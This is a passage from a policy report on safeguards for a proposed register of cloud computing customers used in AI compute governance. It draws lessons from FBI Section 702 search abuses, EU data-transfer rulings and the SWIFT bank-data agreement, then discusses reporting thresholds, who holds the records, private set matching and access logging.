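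Those auditors have also lost some of their standing. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to establish an Office of Internal Auditing under its own assistant director, one of the bureau's senior posts. The office developed tools that gave managers information about their staff's searches almost immediately, but the FBI never filled the office's many vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its employees that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director. The office's director resigned the next month, and an acting section chief took over. By December 2025 the auditors were working within the Inspection Division.

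The oversight board's staff said that the function of the FBI's auditors had not changed and that there were still seven of them. Their move to the Inspection Division could even help, because that division already handles cases of reckless or deliberate misconduct. But the head of the auditors no longer has the rank of assistant director, and a less senior official will probably find it harder to challenge the heads of field offices or obtain more staff. The Justice Department's lawyers also told the inspector general that the auditors lacked the expertise to take over reporting violations.

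The more serious weakness is that most of the overseers work for the executive branch. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* points out that the Trump administration dismissed inspectors general at several agencies around the same time as the board's members. Having several offices protects against the failure of one, but much less against a President who wants all of them to be lenient. Somewhat reassuringly, the Justice Department ruled against the FBI's filter in February 2025, within weeks of the dismissals. Still, the surveillance court's judges are the only regular overseers the President cannot dismiss, and they depend heavily on the executive branch to tell them what has gone wrong.

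### A compute register without its outside check

A law creating a register of cloud computing customers might make a new board the register's only outside check, partly to reassure cloud companies and their customers. Suppose the board had five members and needed three to open an inquiry. A President could prevent new inquiries by dismissing three members in a single day, or by leaving seats empty as terms expired. The agencies could still search the register, because they would not need the board's consent. If an official then looked up which AI start-ups the President's opponents had invested in, and what computing power those companies rented, there might be nobody outside the executive branch with the clearance to inspect the search logs. Customers could easily fail to notice that the check had gone, because the statute would still describe the board as a safeguard and any remaining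 members and staff might still publish reports.

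## Foreign customers: European court rulings and the bank-transfer data agreement

The FBI needs an attorney's approval to search Section 702 data for an American's name, but not for a Belgian's. Most of the search reforms since 2018 also protect only Americans. Similar reforms would do little for the people in a compute customer register, because the proposals in Washington cover foreign customers, and the Commerce Department's 2024 rule exempted accounts with only American owners.

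European institutions have fought two long disputes over American access to their citizens' data, one about personal data that companies send to the United States and the other about records of bank transfers. The United States made real concessions in both, but it is doubtful that any would apply to cloud customers' records.

### Protections that depend on being American

The Constitution protects foreigners abroad less than it protects US persons. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not stop American agents from searching a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. Congress and the agencies have since added protections by statute and policy, mostly for US persons.

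| | US person | Foreigner abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a Section 702 target | Not allowed | Allowed if the analyst expects foreign intelligence |
| FBI search of stored data for the person | Three legal tests, prior approval and a later audit | The three tests, with audits of some searches |
| Name in intelligence reports | Normally masked | No masking rule |
| Keeping data nobody has assessed | Usually five years from the end of the certification | The same |
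| Warrant to read messages, if reformers succeed | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Complaints | Ordinary courts, if the person can prove an injury | A special review process, for people in certain countries |

Analysts may not target a foreign student in Ohio under Section 702, because they may not target anyone inside the United States. But a student on a visa is not a US person, so the extra rules on FBI searches do not apply.

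MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) describes the recent protections as stricter "especially for US citizens". Nobody publishes figures for FBI searches about foreigners, so there is no way to tell whether those searches fell along with searches about Americans.

### Why the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield

EU law generally bars companies from sending personal data out of the EU unless the data stays protected. The easiest way to meet this condition is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. A Spanish firm can then use an American payroll service almost as freely as a Spanish one.

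The Commission has made three such decisions about the United States. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Lawyers call the rulings Schrems I and Schrems II, after Max Schrems, an Austrian activist who complained about Facebook's transfers after the Snowden leaks.

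EU law allows a government to interfere with privacy only as far as is strictly necessary. In Schrems II, the judges found nothing in Section 702 that held the agencies to this standard when they monitored foreigners. They found the surveillance court's oversight insufficient because the court approves yearly certifications and does not check whether each target is proper.

The judges also found that Europeans had no effective remedy. Privacy Shield had offered them an ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would look into complaints. But the government could dismiss the ombudsperson, who could not give orders to the intelligence agencies. The court did not accept the ombudsperson as a substitute for an independent tribunal.

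The judges struck down Privacy Shield because of what the surveillance rules allowed, not because of any proven misuse of data. Even a compliance rate above 99% would not have changed the ruling. Better auditing cannot fix this kind of failure, which is different from the FBI's improper searches.

The court left companies a second way to transfer data, standard contractual clauses, in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. The sender must check whether American law lets the recipient keep that promise, so the surveillance rules matter whichever method a company uses.

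### What Executive Order 14086 gave foreigners

President Biden responded to the ruling with *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which requires that signals intelligence (broadly, intercepting communications) be "necessary to advance a validated intelligence priority" and proportionate to it. The agencies must weigh the effect on everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality, and consider less intrusive sources first.

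The necessity test is looser than it sounds, and probably looser than the European one. Interception can pass it even when there are other ways to get the information. The order lists twelve legitimate objectives, one of which covers threats such as climate change, public health risks and "geographic rivalry". The President can add objectives and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

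The order's rules on keeping and sharing data are firmer. An agency may keep a foreigner's personal information only if it could keep comparable information about an American, and for no longer. It may share a foreigner's information only if the information falls into a category that could be shared about an American, and not merely because the person is foreign.

The order also set up a way to complain. If a woman in Belgium suspects that American agencies have mishandled her data, the process has four steps:

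1. She complains to the Belgian data protection authority, which confirms her identity and passes the complaint to Washington. She does not have to prove that the agencies collected anything.
2. ODNI's civil liberties officer investigates, and can order the agencies to correct a violation, for example by deleting data.
3. If she or an agency is dissatisfied, three judges of the new Data Protection Review Court review the decision. A special advocate with a security clearance argues for her interests.
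4. She receives a standard reply, that the review either found no violation or led to an order to put one right. The reply does not tell her which, or whether the agencies ever had her data.

The Attorney General appoints the judges from outside the government and may remove them only for misconduct, incapacity and similar causes. The intelligence agencies must obey their decisions. On paper this is a great improvement on the ombudsperson, but complainants cannot tell whether the process works because they cannot tell whether they won.

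PCLOB reported in November 2025 that ODNI had received only one qualifying complaint since the complaint process opened in July 2023, and was still deciding it. The review court had therefore probably not ruled on any complaints by then. It seems more likely that few Europeans know about the process, or see much point in a complaint that ends with the same letter whatever the outcome, than that they have few grievances.

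The process is also open only to people in countries that the Attorney General has designated. Under the order, a country qualifies only if its own laws protect Americans' data from its intelligence agencies. The EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Britain and Switzerland qualify, but a customer in Japan or Brazil has no equivalent right.

### The Latombe judgment and the pending appeal

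The Commission accepted the order as sufficient and in July 2023 adopted its third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court. He also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

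Latombe argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court rejected the whole challenge on 3 September 2025. It assessed the review court's independence by the safeguards its judges actually had, and did not object that an executive order rather than a statute had created that court. It also held that reviewing bulk collection afterwards could be enough.

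The General Court assessed the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023 and did not consider the upheavals of 2025, which limits the reassurance its judgment gives. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the other parties include Ireland and the United States (Court of Justice of the EU, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). By then, more than 3,700 organisations had signed up to the framework, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting their own new challenge.

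European authorities have reacted more to the Supreme Court's June ruling on the FTC, which polices the companies in the framework, than to the oversight board's loss of members. In a letter of 31 July 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the chair of the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission to examine whether the framework still worked now that a President could dismiss the FTC's members at will. The letter did not mention the oversight board. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told the conference Duball covered that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

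Her distinction is correct, but it makes the silence about PCLOB odd, because the board deals with government access, and the Court of Justice struck down both earlier arrangements over government access. Biden's order encourages the board to review the complaints process every year and requires the Attorney General to consult it on the choice of judges. The board has met Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible, to discuss its continuing role, and the Commission has left its decision in force. The dispute over the board continues in the United States, where James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the courts in November to protect its members.

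The complaints process can run without the board's reviews, so a weak board would not by itself disable it. The harder problem is whether the review court can stay independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems's group noyb points out that the court is part of the Justice Department and that Trump could change Biden's order at any time.

Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They proposed a similar design in 2022, so they have some stake in it. They argue that the Supreme Court limited only what Congress may impose on a President, not the limits a government puts on itself. In the Watergate case of 1974, the Court held that a Justice Department regulation bound the government while it remained in force. A regulation also protects the review court's judges, and the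 department cannot quietly ignore it.

Christakis and his colleagues are probably right about the law as it stands, but they show only that Trump would have to repeal the protections openly. He could still do so, because a President can revoke an executive order by signing another one. European customers would at least see that happen, and the Commission could then suspend its decision.

### Whether the order covers cloud customers' records

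Executive Order 14086 applies to "signals intelligence activities" but doesn't define the term, though it defines "bulk collection" and a dozen others. Each agency may issue guidance on which of its activities the order covers. That guidance may be classified, and the civil liberties officer and the review court must treat it as binding. So a European's complaint about a register might fail because of guidance that neither she nor her government had seen.

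Nobody has tested the order on this kind of record, so these conclusions are inferences from its text. The order applies if the NSA obtains a customer's stored files or sign-in records through a Section 702 directive, because it expressly covers surveillance under FISA. It probably doesn't apply if a cloud company sends a customer's details to the Commerce Department under a reporting rule, because Commerce is not an intelligence agency and reading a report that a company had to file is not interception in any ordinary sense.

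It is less clear whether the order would apply under a law like the draft bill of January 2026, which would send records straight to the intelligence agencies. The order binds those agencies, but only in their signals intelligence work, and they could reasonably say that a customer list from Amazon is a business record rather than signals intelligence. They could also apply the order's safeguards anyway, and outsiders might not learn which they had chosen.

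Even if the order did apply, many compute customers could not use it, because only individuals may complain, and they may not do so on behalf of an organisation. Suppose a start-up in Lyon believes that American officials have been studying its chip rentals to work out when it will release its next model. The company could not complain, and although one of its engineers could, the complaint could only be about personal details such as the times and places of sign-ins, not about the company's chip rentals.

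The order bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, a rule that would matter to the start-up. But if the order does not cover the register, this rule does not apply to it either, and the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business.

European law, meanwhile, would restrict what the provider could hand over. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign government's demand for personal data is not in itself a valid reason to hand it over, and European authorities expect such demands to rest on an international agreement. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, similarly requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing companies' non-personal data when that access would conflict with European law. An American provider with European customers could therefore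 break European law by obeying an American order. A European company had already faced this kind of conflict over bank records.

### How Europe gained a say over bank-transfer records

SWIFT is a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks around the world. A message typically includes the amount and the names and account numbers of the sender and recipient. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding these messages from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, to trace terrorists' money. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken European data protection rules by complying, though it cleared the company two years later.

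SWIFT then reorganised its network, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks in Europe. The US Treasury could no longer easily obtain them by subpoena, so it needed Europe's cooperation. EU governments agreed to an interim deal, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement with more safeguards took effect that August.

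The programme's history matters for cloud records because the United States ran it on its own terms for almost nine years and accepted European checks only after the data had moved out of its reach.

### From the Treasury's request to deletion

The 2010 agreement covers only terrorism and its financing. It works in these steps:

1. The Treasury writes a request that specifies types of message, countries and dates, explains why it needs them, and is as narrow as possible. It may not ask for euro payments made through the single euro payments area, which covers most ordinary transfers within Europe.
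2. The Treasury sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague. Europol checks the request against these conditions, and SWIFT may not send the data until Europol approves.
3. SWIFT sends the messages to the Treasury, which must store them separately from its other data and may not connect them to any other database.
4. Before searching, an analyst must already have information that links the particular person to terrorism, and must record it. The agreement bans data mining and automated profiling.
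5. Independent overseers, some of whom SWIFT appoints and one of whom the European Commission appoints, review the searches. They can watch in real time, ask for more justification, and block a search.
6. The Treasury must delete messages that no search has extracted within five years of receiving them. It may keep extracted information only as long as the specific investigation or prosecution requires.

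The SWIFT overseers can stop a search before the analyst reads the results, and one of them answers to a foreign institution. Section 702 has no equivalent; the Justice Department audits the FBI's searches afterwards.

The steps also address several problems in the FBI's record. Staff cannot search the bank data by accident from a general search box, because the data is not connected to anything else. A person's arrest at a protest would not justify a search, because the link to terrorism has to exist beforehand. The Treasury must delete each message within five years of receiving it, whereas the NSA's five years begin only when the yearly certification expires.

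### What the joint reviews found

European and American officials review the programme together every few years. They counted 22,838 searches over 17 months in the review published in 2014, and 27,095 over 22 months in the one published in 2017. The monthly average fell from about 1,340 to about 1,230, which is roughly 40 a day. A few overseers can properly examine 40 searches a day, but they could not have examined the millions that the FBI ran in 2021.

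The overseers have blocked a small number of searches, usually because the search terms were too broad. The low number could mean that analysts are careful or that the overseers are lenient. Analysts are probably more careful because the overseers can block a search in real time.

The Commission's 2019 review found that the arrangement produced about 71,000 leads for European investigators between 2016 and 2018, compared with about 9,000 in the previous review period. A lead can be just a single account number, so the total does not measure how many plots the data exposed. But investigators have said that after Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the data helped them trace within hours how he had moved his money.

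Critics have focused on Europol's review of the requests. Europol's data protection supervisors inspected the first requests in late 2010 and found them too vague to check properly. The Treasury had given some of its reasons only orally, to a few Europol staff, who could not write them down. Europol had approved every request anyway. It receives leads from the programme, so it has an interest in the transfers continuing. When the supervisors returned a year later, the requests had more detail but still described a massive and regular transfer of data.

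SWIFT's system sorts messages by type, country and date, not by customer name, so each request results in a bulk transfer that includes the payments of many people whom nobody suspects. The safeguards limit who can look at those payments, but a strict critic would say that the collection itself is the harm. The EU considered building its own system, which would have searched the data in Europe and sent only the results to Washington. The Commission dropped the idea in 2013, partly because of the cost.

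Secrecy makes the checks hard for outsiders to judge. In 2014 the United States refused to let the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, read a report on Europol's role. European politicians also had little power to end the arrangement. After press reports that the NSA was tapping SWIFT's network directly, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 in October 2013 to suspend the agreement. The vote did not bind the Commission, which accepted American assurances and left the agreement in place.

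If the NSA did tap the network, the agreement's safeguards did not apply to the data it took. An agreement that covers one channel cannot protect data that an agency can also obtain through another. A cloud register would have the same weakness, because agencies could also obtain customers' data under Section 702.

### Allied governments' worries and the American reply

The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026) describes thousands of European organisations as dependent on American cloud providers. In 2024, according to Allison and Triolo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing. Governments in Europe and Asia were already uneasy about that dependence because they had seen Washington use control of key technologies as a weapon. Under the 2024 rule, Washington could have ordered a provider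 to cut off a customer without explaining how it had decided.

France has objected most. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, caused a political backlash in France by confirming that courts could order American companies to produce data stored abroad. French AI experts later warned President Emmanuel Macron that the cloud reporting plans threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' AI development. Allison and Triolo suggest that Mistral, a French AI company with influence in Macron's government, may explain some of the opposition. The company's fears could still be reasonable, since its rivals include the companies that would hold its records.

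Companies can do little to reassure such customers. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had never happened. American providers now sell European customers "sovereign" services with local staff and data centres, but an American-owned provider is still subject to American orders.

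American officials reply that allied governments conduct similar surveillance and benefit from America's. Two months after Schrems II, ODNI and the Commerce and Justice departments published a paper arguing that the United States often shares Section 702 intelligence with EU countries, and that this protects Europeans too. France, Germany and Britain all have laws that let their agencies intercept foreigners' communications in bulk. Like American law, those laws give foreigners fewer protections than residents in some respects. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, so European judges have had more scope to examine American surveillance than French surveillance.

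The reply that Europe holds the United States to rules it does not apply to its own members is mostly fair about interception, but less convincing about a register of foreign customers. In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a British practice that required telephone and internet companies to pass everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. It held that EU law does not allow such a general and indiscriminate transfer, even for national security. Cloud billing records are not traffic data, so the ruling does not settle whether a register would be lawful. But a standing duty to report every foreign customer looks more like the British practice than like Section 702, where an analyst has to pick a target. If Europe objected to a register, it would be holding the United States to a rule that it has applied to one of its own members.

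Allison and Triolo expected the objections to slow an American scheme but not to stop it. As an alternative, they suggested that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would confirm that a customer had reported, without routinely sending foreign companies' details to Washington. This arrangement would answer much of the French complaint, but it would be slow to negotiate and only as reliable as its least diligent member. Allison and Triolo acknowledged that it would eventually need some agreement with China.

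### Customers who go elsewhere

The equivalent failure for a compute customer register would be that allied customers stop using American providers, or that their governments refuse to share in the oversight. A Danish drug company might care much less about the FBI reading its bill than about officials in a department that promotes American exports seeing how many chips it rents and when. It could move its next project to a European provider, and a laboratory with something to hide could move to a provider in a country that keeps no records. Each departure would make the register less complete, and the customers who left would not be a random sample. If the EU also told its providers not to cooperate, each government would see only half of a training run split between Virginia and Frankfurt. SWIFT's move to European servers gave the Treasury a reason to negotiate, but SWIFT was a single company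 with nearly all the data, whereas cloud customers can leave one at a time without anyone in Washington noticing.

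## What the cases share and what rules a compute customer register would need

The January 2026 draft bill would send foreign customers' records to the intelligence agencies but set almost no rules for how the agencies use them. Those rules would have to come from the statute or from later agency procedures, and the Section 702 cases are the best available evidence of which rules work in practice. Cloud records also differ from intercepted messages in ways that make some rules easier to enforce and others harder.

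### The cases side by side

| Case | What went wrong | Who found it | How long it went on | What fixed it | Evidence for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches | Tens of thousands of improper searches | Justice Department lawyers | About five years, from 2016 to the main reforms of 2021 | Section 702 data off by default, attorney approval, written reasons | Good for recorded searches, but it covers one year and nobody can separate the reforms |
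| FBI search filter | Searches that left no record | Justice Department lawyers visiting a field office | About ten years | Software that logs each use | Thin, since the court reportedly found similar tools in 2026 |
| Internet backbone | Domestic messages collected in bundles | The government, which told the court in 2011 | At least three years, and six more until "about" collection ended | Narrower collection and deletion | Strong, because the agencies have not resumed the practice |
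| Telephone records | Companies sent records no order covered | NSA analysts | About two years | Deletion, then the end of the programme | The first repair failed within months |
| Wider law of 2024 | More companies and more purposes | Nobody had to find it, because Congress voted in public | Still in force when the law lapsed | A Justice Department promise about companies, and court limits on the drug rules | Mostly the department's own word |
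| Oversight board | Loss of its quorum | Public at once | Since January 2025 | Nothing so far | None |
| Europeans' data | No independent remedy | The EU's top court, after a private complaint | Four years under Privacy Shield | The 2022 executive order | One qualifying complaint by November 2025 |
| Bank transfers | Requests too vague to check | Europol's data protection supervisors | A few months | More detailed requests | Partial, since the transfers stayed very large |

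Europe's supervisors found the problem with the bank-transfer requests within months because they had the right to inspect the requests on site. The hidden failures on the American side lasted between two and ten years, and the people who found them worked inside the government and could see the systems or the data. Customers listed in a compute register would also be poorly placed to notice a problem, because they would not find out when an official looked at their billing records.

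Fixes worked best when they removed the chance to make the mistake. Accidental searches mostly ended when the FBI's software stopped including Section 702 data by default, and the NSA cannot misuse messages it no longer collects. Fixes that depended on staff following instructions did worse. NSA analysts kept searching upstream data for Americans for years after the 2011 ban. The FBI required written reasons for searches, but until September 2023 staff wrote the reason after running the search, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that some found ways to read the results without writing one. These workarounds stopped when the software began requiring the reason first.

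The 2024 law and the board's lost quorum are a separate problem, because no employee broke a rule and no audit could have found a violation. A register could comply fully with its rules while Congress widened its purposes and a President removed the members of the body that reviewed it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Customer records contain no messages, so an official who reads a cloud bill learns much less about a person than one who reads their email. A careless search of these records usually does less harm to privacy, and the harm is more likely to be commercial, such as revealing how many chips a start-up is renting six months before it releases a model.

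A register of very large users would also be far smaller, with perhaps a thousand entries, whereas a single order under the old telephone programme could cover more than 100 million people. Lawyers could check every use of the register. But a short list weakens any rule about searching, because an official can read a thousand rows in an afternoon without typing a name. Some FBI staff reportedly scroll through messages by hand to avoid running a search, and this would be easy with a register. The rules would have to cover opening the list as well as searching it.

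Many compute customers are companies, which makes some abuses easier to detect and challenge. A company that loses access to its chips notices the same day and can afford a lawyer, whereas a person whose email the NSA has collected may never find out. But the complaints process that Europeans won is open only to individuals, so companies could not use it.

The other big difference is that NSA analysts pick each Section 702 target, while a register would cover every customer above a certain size, suspicious or not. In that respect, a register looks worse than Section 702 and is closer to the telephone programme that Congress ended in 2015.

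Urgency differs too. The FBI often searches for the victims of an attack already under way, while export control cases tend to take months. A rule slow enough to be dangerous for the FBI might only annoy an official checking who rents chips.

### What providers would report, and above what size

The safest report is short, with a fixed list of contents: the customer's legal name, country and owners, the type of chip, the chip hours and the dates. Providers already have most of this. As Heim and colleagues point out, they can't learn finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without looking at the customer's code and files. A law that required those details would make a register much more like Section 702.

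The telephone case supports a rule fixing which data the register may contain, because a company sent the NSA data that the agency had not asked for. The older internet metadata programme also supports this rule, because it went beyond its permitted categories from the start. Providers would have to test each feed before sending it and let an outside auditor compare samples with the providers' own files. This would cost money whenever they changed their billing software.

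Investigators could reasonably complain that the short list omits what they need most. The Singapore trading company that connects only from Shenzhen looks ordinary until someone sees its sign-in records. Providers could keep those records and hand them over when investigators request them for a named customer, though this would cause some delay.

A usage threshold would do more than any other rule to limit the number of innocent people affected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American providers have 100,000 foreign customers, 200 of whom have links to an entity on a government blacklist. A checking system detects 95% of the linked customers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Checking every customer would detect 190 linked customers and wrongly flag 1,996 others. If the government checked only the 1,000 largest users, 100 of whom have such links, it would detect 95 linked customers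 and wrongly flag 18 others.

| | All 100,000 customers | The 1,000 largest users |
|---|---|---|
| Linked customers correctly flagged | 95% of 200 = 190 | 95% of 100 = 95 |
| Innocent customers wrongly flagged | 2% of 99,800 = 1,996 | 2% of 900 = 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 84% |
| Linked customers missed | 10 | 105 |

The checking system is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because 1 in 10 of the largest users has a link, compared with 1 in 500 customers overall. If each flag takes an investigator one working day, the full list would take about ten people a year and the short list would take one person six months.

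With the threshold, the system fails to find 105 linked customers, more than half the total. It misses five large users and does not check the other 100 because they are too small. How much this matters depends on the scheme's purpose. A customer below the threshold cannot train a very large model alone, so a scheme aimed at such models loses little unless customers split their work among many accounts. A size threshold is the wrong tool for finding hackers, because they need only one cheap server and the search must therefore cover small customers.

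A second check on the full list could replace the threshold. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep about 181 of the 190 correct flags and only about 40 of the 1,996 wrong ones. It would then find nearly twice as many linked customers as the threshold does, with about 22 more false alarms. But the mistakes would probably be related, since both checks are likely to wrongly flag a firm that shares a name with a blacklisted one. The second check would also require more information about nearly 2,000 innocent customers.

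Thresholds go out of date as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for an international means of pausing AI training, points out that better training methods steadily reduce the computing a given model needs. If the amount halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the original threshold. The paper suggests that an expert panel revise the number regularly, guided by tests of what models can do, and that regulators be able to act quickly. The EU already lets the European Commission change its thresholds without the full approval of Parliament.

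The drawback of letting an agency lower the threshold quickly is that it can enlarge the register without anyone's approval. When Congress widened Section 702 in 2024, it at least held a public vote. One compromise would let the agency lower the threshold immediately but require it to publish an estimate of how many customers this adds. The change would expire after a year unless Congress confirmed it.

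A threshold for customers also misses companies that train models in their own data centres, including some of the largest developers. Egan and Heim raised this problem in their 2023 scheme and suggested these companies might have to keep equivalent records on themselves.

### Who would hold the records

| | Intelligence agency | Civilian agency | Providers, searched on request |
|---|---|---|---|
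| Looking up one customer | Seconds | Seconds | Days, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Browsing every customer | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Closest past failure | The FBI's batch searches and unlogged filter | The spread to new purposes | The telephone companies' faulty records |
| Who can check | People with security clearances | Inspectors, Congress and sometimes the public | Both sides, by comparing the agency's log with the provider's |
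| Allied governments' likely reaction | Hostile | Wary | Least hostile |

The best argument for having an intelligence agency hold the register is that it knows things nobody else does. The NSA might learn from an intercepted message that a trading company is a front, and it could check the company against the register without telling anyone. But the FBI's history shows that staff may misuse a large collection of records they can search at will, and classified logs would keep most outsiders from checking how the register was used.

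A civilian agency would work more openly. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run their scheme, and the department already enforces export controls. It would have to hire people who understand AI computing, and a central database would attract hackers whichever agency held it. Foreign customers would object that the department also promotes American business. Intelligence agencies could also ask Commerce for a copy of the register, so the law would have to forbid transferring the whole register. Otherwise, choosing a civilian agency to hold it would make little difference.

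Leaving records with the providers means there is no central list for officials to browse. This worked for telephone records, where each request had to begin with a number a judge had approved. But it is slower, reveals to the provider's staff whom the government suspects, and prevents the agency from seeing the provider's mistakes. The delay is probably tolerable, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the cloud market in 2024 and three requests would therefore cover most customers. Investigators would object that this is still too slow during an attack, so Congress could require providers to answer emergency requests within hours and have a judge review the requests afterwards.

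A mixed arrangement seems better than any of the three alone. Providers would keep the files, Commerce would receive short reports on the very largest users and on customers who matched a high-risk description, and the intelligence agencies would ask about named customers. Egan and Heim proposed something close to this. Their scheme also requires providers to share information about customers with each other, because a customer can split a training run among several providers, and they recommended that the government publish guidance on how competitors may do so without breaking antitrust law.

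### Matching names without sharing the lists

Cryptography could reduce how much data agencies and cloud providers have to share. An agency has a list of suspect entities, which may be secret, and a provider has a list of customers. *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains how private set intersection lets them find the names on both lists without revealing the others.

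A classic version of the method works as follows:

1. Both sides turn each name into a number, h, using the same public formula.
2. The agency raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the provider raises its own to a secret power b. They use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly undo this step.
3. They exchange the results, and each side applies its own secret power to what it has received.
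4. A name on both lists now has the same value on both, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. All the other values look random.

The agency learns which of its suspects are customers, and the provider need not learn whom the agency suspects. The technique is no longer experimental, since it has been used for a real task. By its own account, the contractor Galois took two months to build a system that let the US Department of Education link databases whose owners could not share them.

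Exact matching would miss a customer who spells a name differently, and transliterated Chinese or Russian names have many spellings. *Reliable Homomorphic Matching for Fuzzy Labeled PSI at Scale* (Uzun, 2026) describes a method that lets a searcher learn only the labels of records similar to the query. Looser matching would presumably also produce more false alarms, the main problem in the worked example. The number of providers is another difficulty. *Scalable Private Set Intersection over Distributed Encrypted Data* (Paik, Koirala and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to match records from thousands of sources while keeping the records encrypted throughout, and lists watchlists as one use.

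The best recent survey of how ready these methods are is *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO judged the technologies largely mature, but found that skilled staff are scarce and that federal guidance on using them is limited. Some are also extremely slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, but the analysis can take up to a million times as long as usual. Checking 1,000 customers against 10,000 suspects means 10 million comparisons, which would take 10 seconds at a microsecond each, but almost four months if each took a million times as long. Good designs avoid comparing every pair, and the basic method above does not need this kind of encryption, so the problem is manageable for a short list.

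A larger weakness is that private matching protects customers only if the agency compiles its list honestly. An agency that entered every company in a business directory would receive the provider's whole customer list. Private matching would not prevent a bulk search like the FBI's search for 19,000 campaign donors. The law would need to limit the length of the list and let an auditor read it.

Some checks don't require customers' names. *Emission Impossible* (2025) proposes that cloud companies report their carbon emissions using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the figures behind it. The same idea could probably let a provider prove how many chip hours it had rented to customers from a given country.

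Proving what a customer did with the chips is much harder. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot cover a whole training run without major optimisation. Some systems check only random portions of the run. Another obstacle is getting cloud companies to cooperate. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to prove which data centre a protected virtual machine is running in, and predicts that the main difficulty with one privacy-protecting version will be persuading them to publish the information it requires.

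### Who may search, and for what purposes

Access should be off by default, limited to a few named staff, and granted for one customer at a time with a written reason. The FBI's record supports each of these rules. For example, improper batch searches almost disappeared once an attorney had to approve every batch.

Most people in a register would be foreigners, and the FBI generally requires neither approval nor a written reason to search for them. Some FBI witnesses said that requiring these for foreigners would burden staff who run dozens or hundreds of searches. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found one mid-sized field office that has required both for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023. Staff there said the attorneys were coping and that agents liked having the "top cover". One office's account of its own policy is weak evidence, but that policy is the only direct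 test of the rule a register would need.

A register also needs a rule that approval to search one customer's records does not automatically cover connected customers. In the telephone programme, approval for one number also covered everyone that number had contacted. The equivalent here is a search for all customers who share a payment card, an owner or an internet address with a suspect. Investigators use such searches to uncover networks of shell companies, so a judge or senior lawyer could approve them separately, once the investigator had seen the first results and could say which connections looked suspicious. The second approval would take a few days.

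The law should list the permitted purposes itself, so that Congress could not widen them just by amending a definition elsewhere. The bank-transfer agreement does this by permitting searches only for terrorism and its financing.

The drawback of a closed list is that an official may come across signs of a serious crime that is not on it, and the public would be justifiably angry if the government had known and done nothing. An exception for threats to life would cover the worst cases but not tax fraud or tariff evasion, and the agencies that handle those would keep asking for access. Congress should probably require them to make those requests to it in public.

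### Logs, deletion and audits

The FBI's filter shows why a compute customer register should log every customer record that anyone opens, including records that software opens on a person's behalf. If an AI tool reads 5,000 accounts to answer one question, the log should list the question and all 5,000 accounts. Auditors could manage the volume by grouping entries by question and reading a sample. This logging is much easier to build into a new system than to add to an old one. The FBI's main Section 702 database is so old that witnesses called it "brittle", and the bureau cannot make some of the changes its own lawyers want. The FBI's internal auditors did not receive search logs from the bureau's second system until March 2025.

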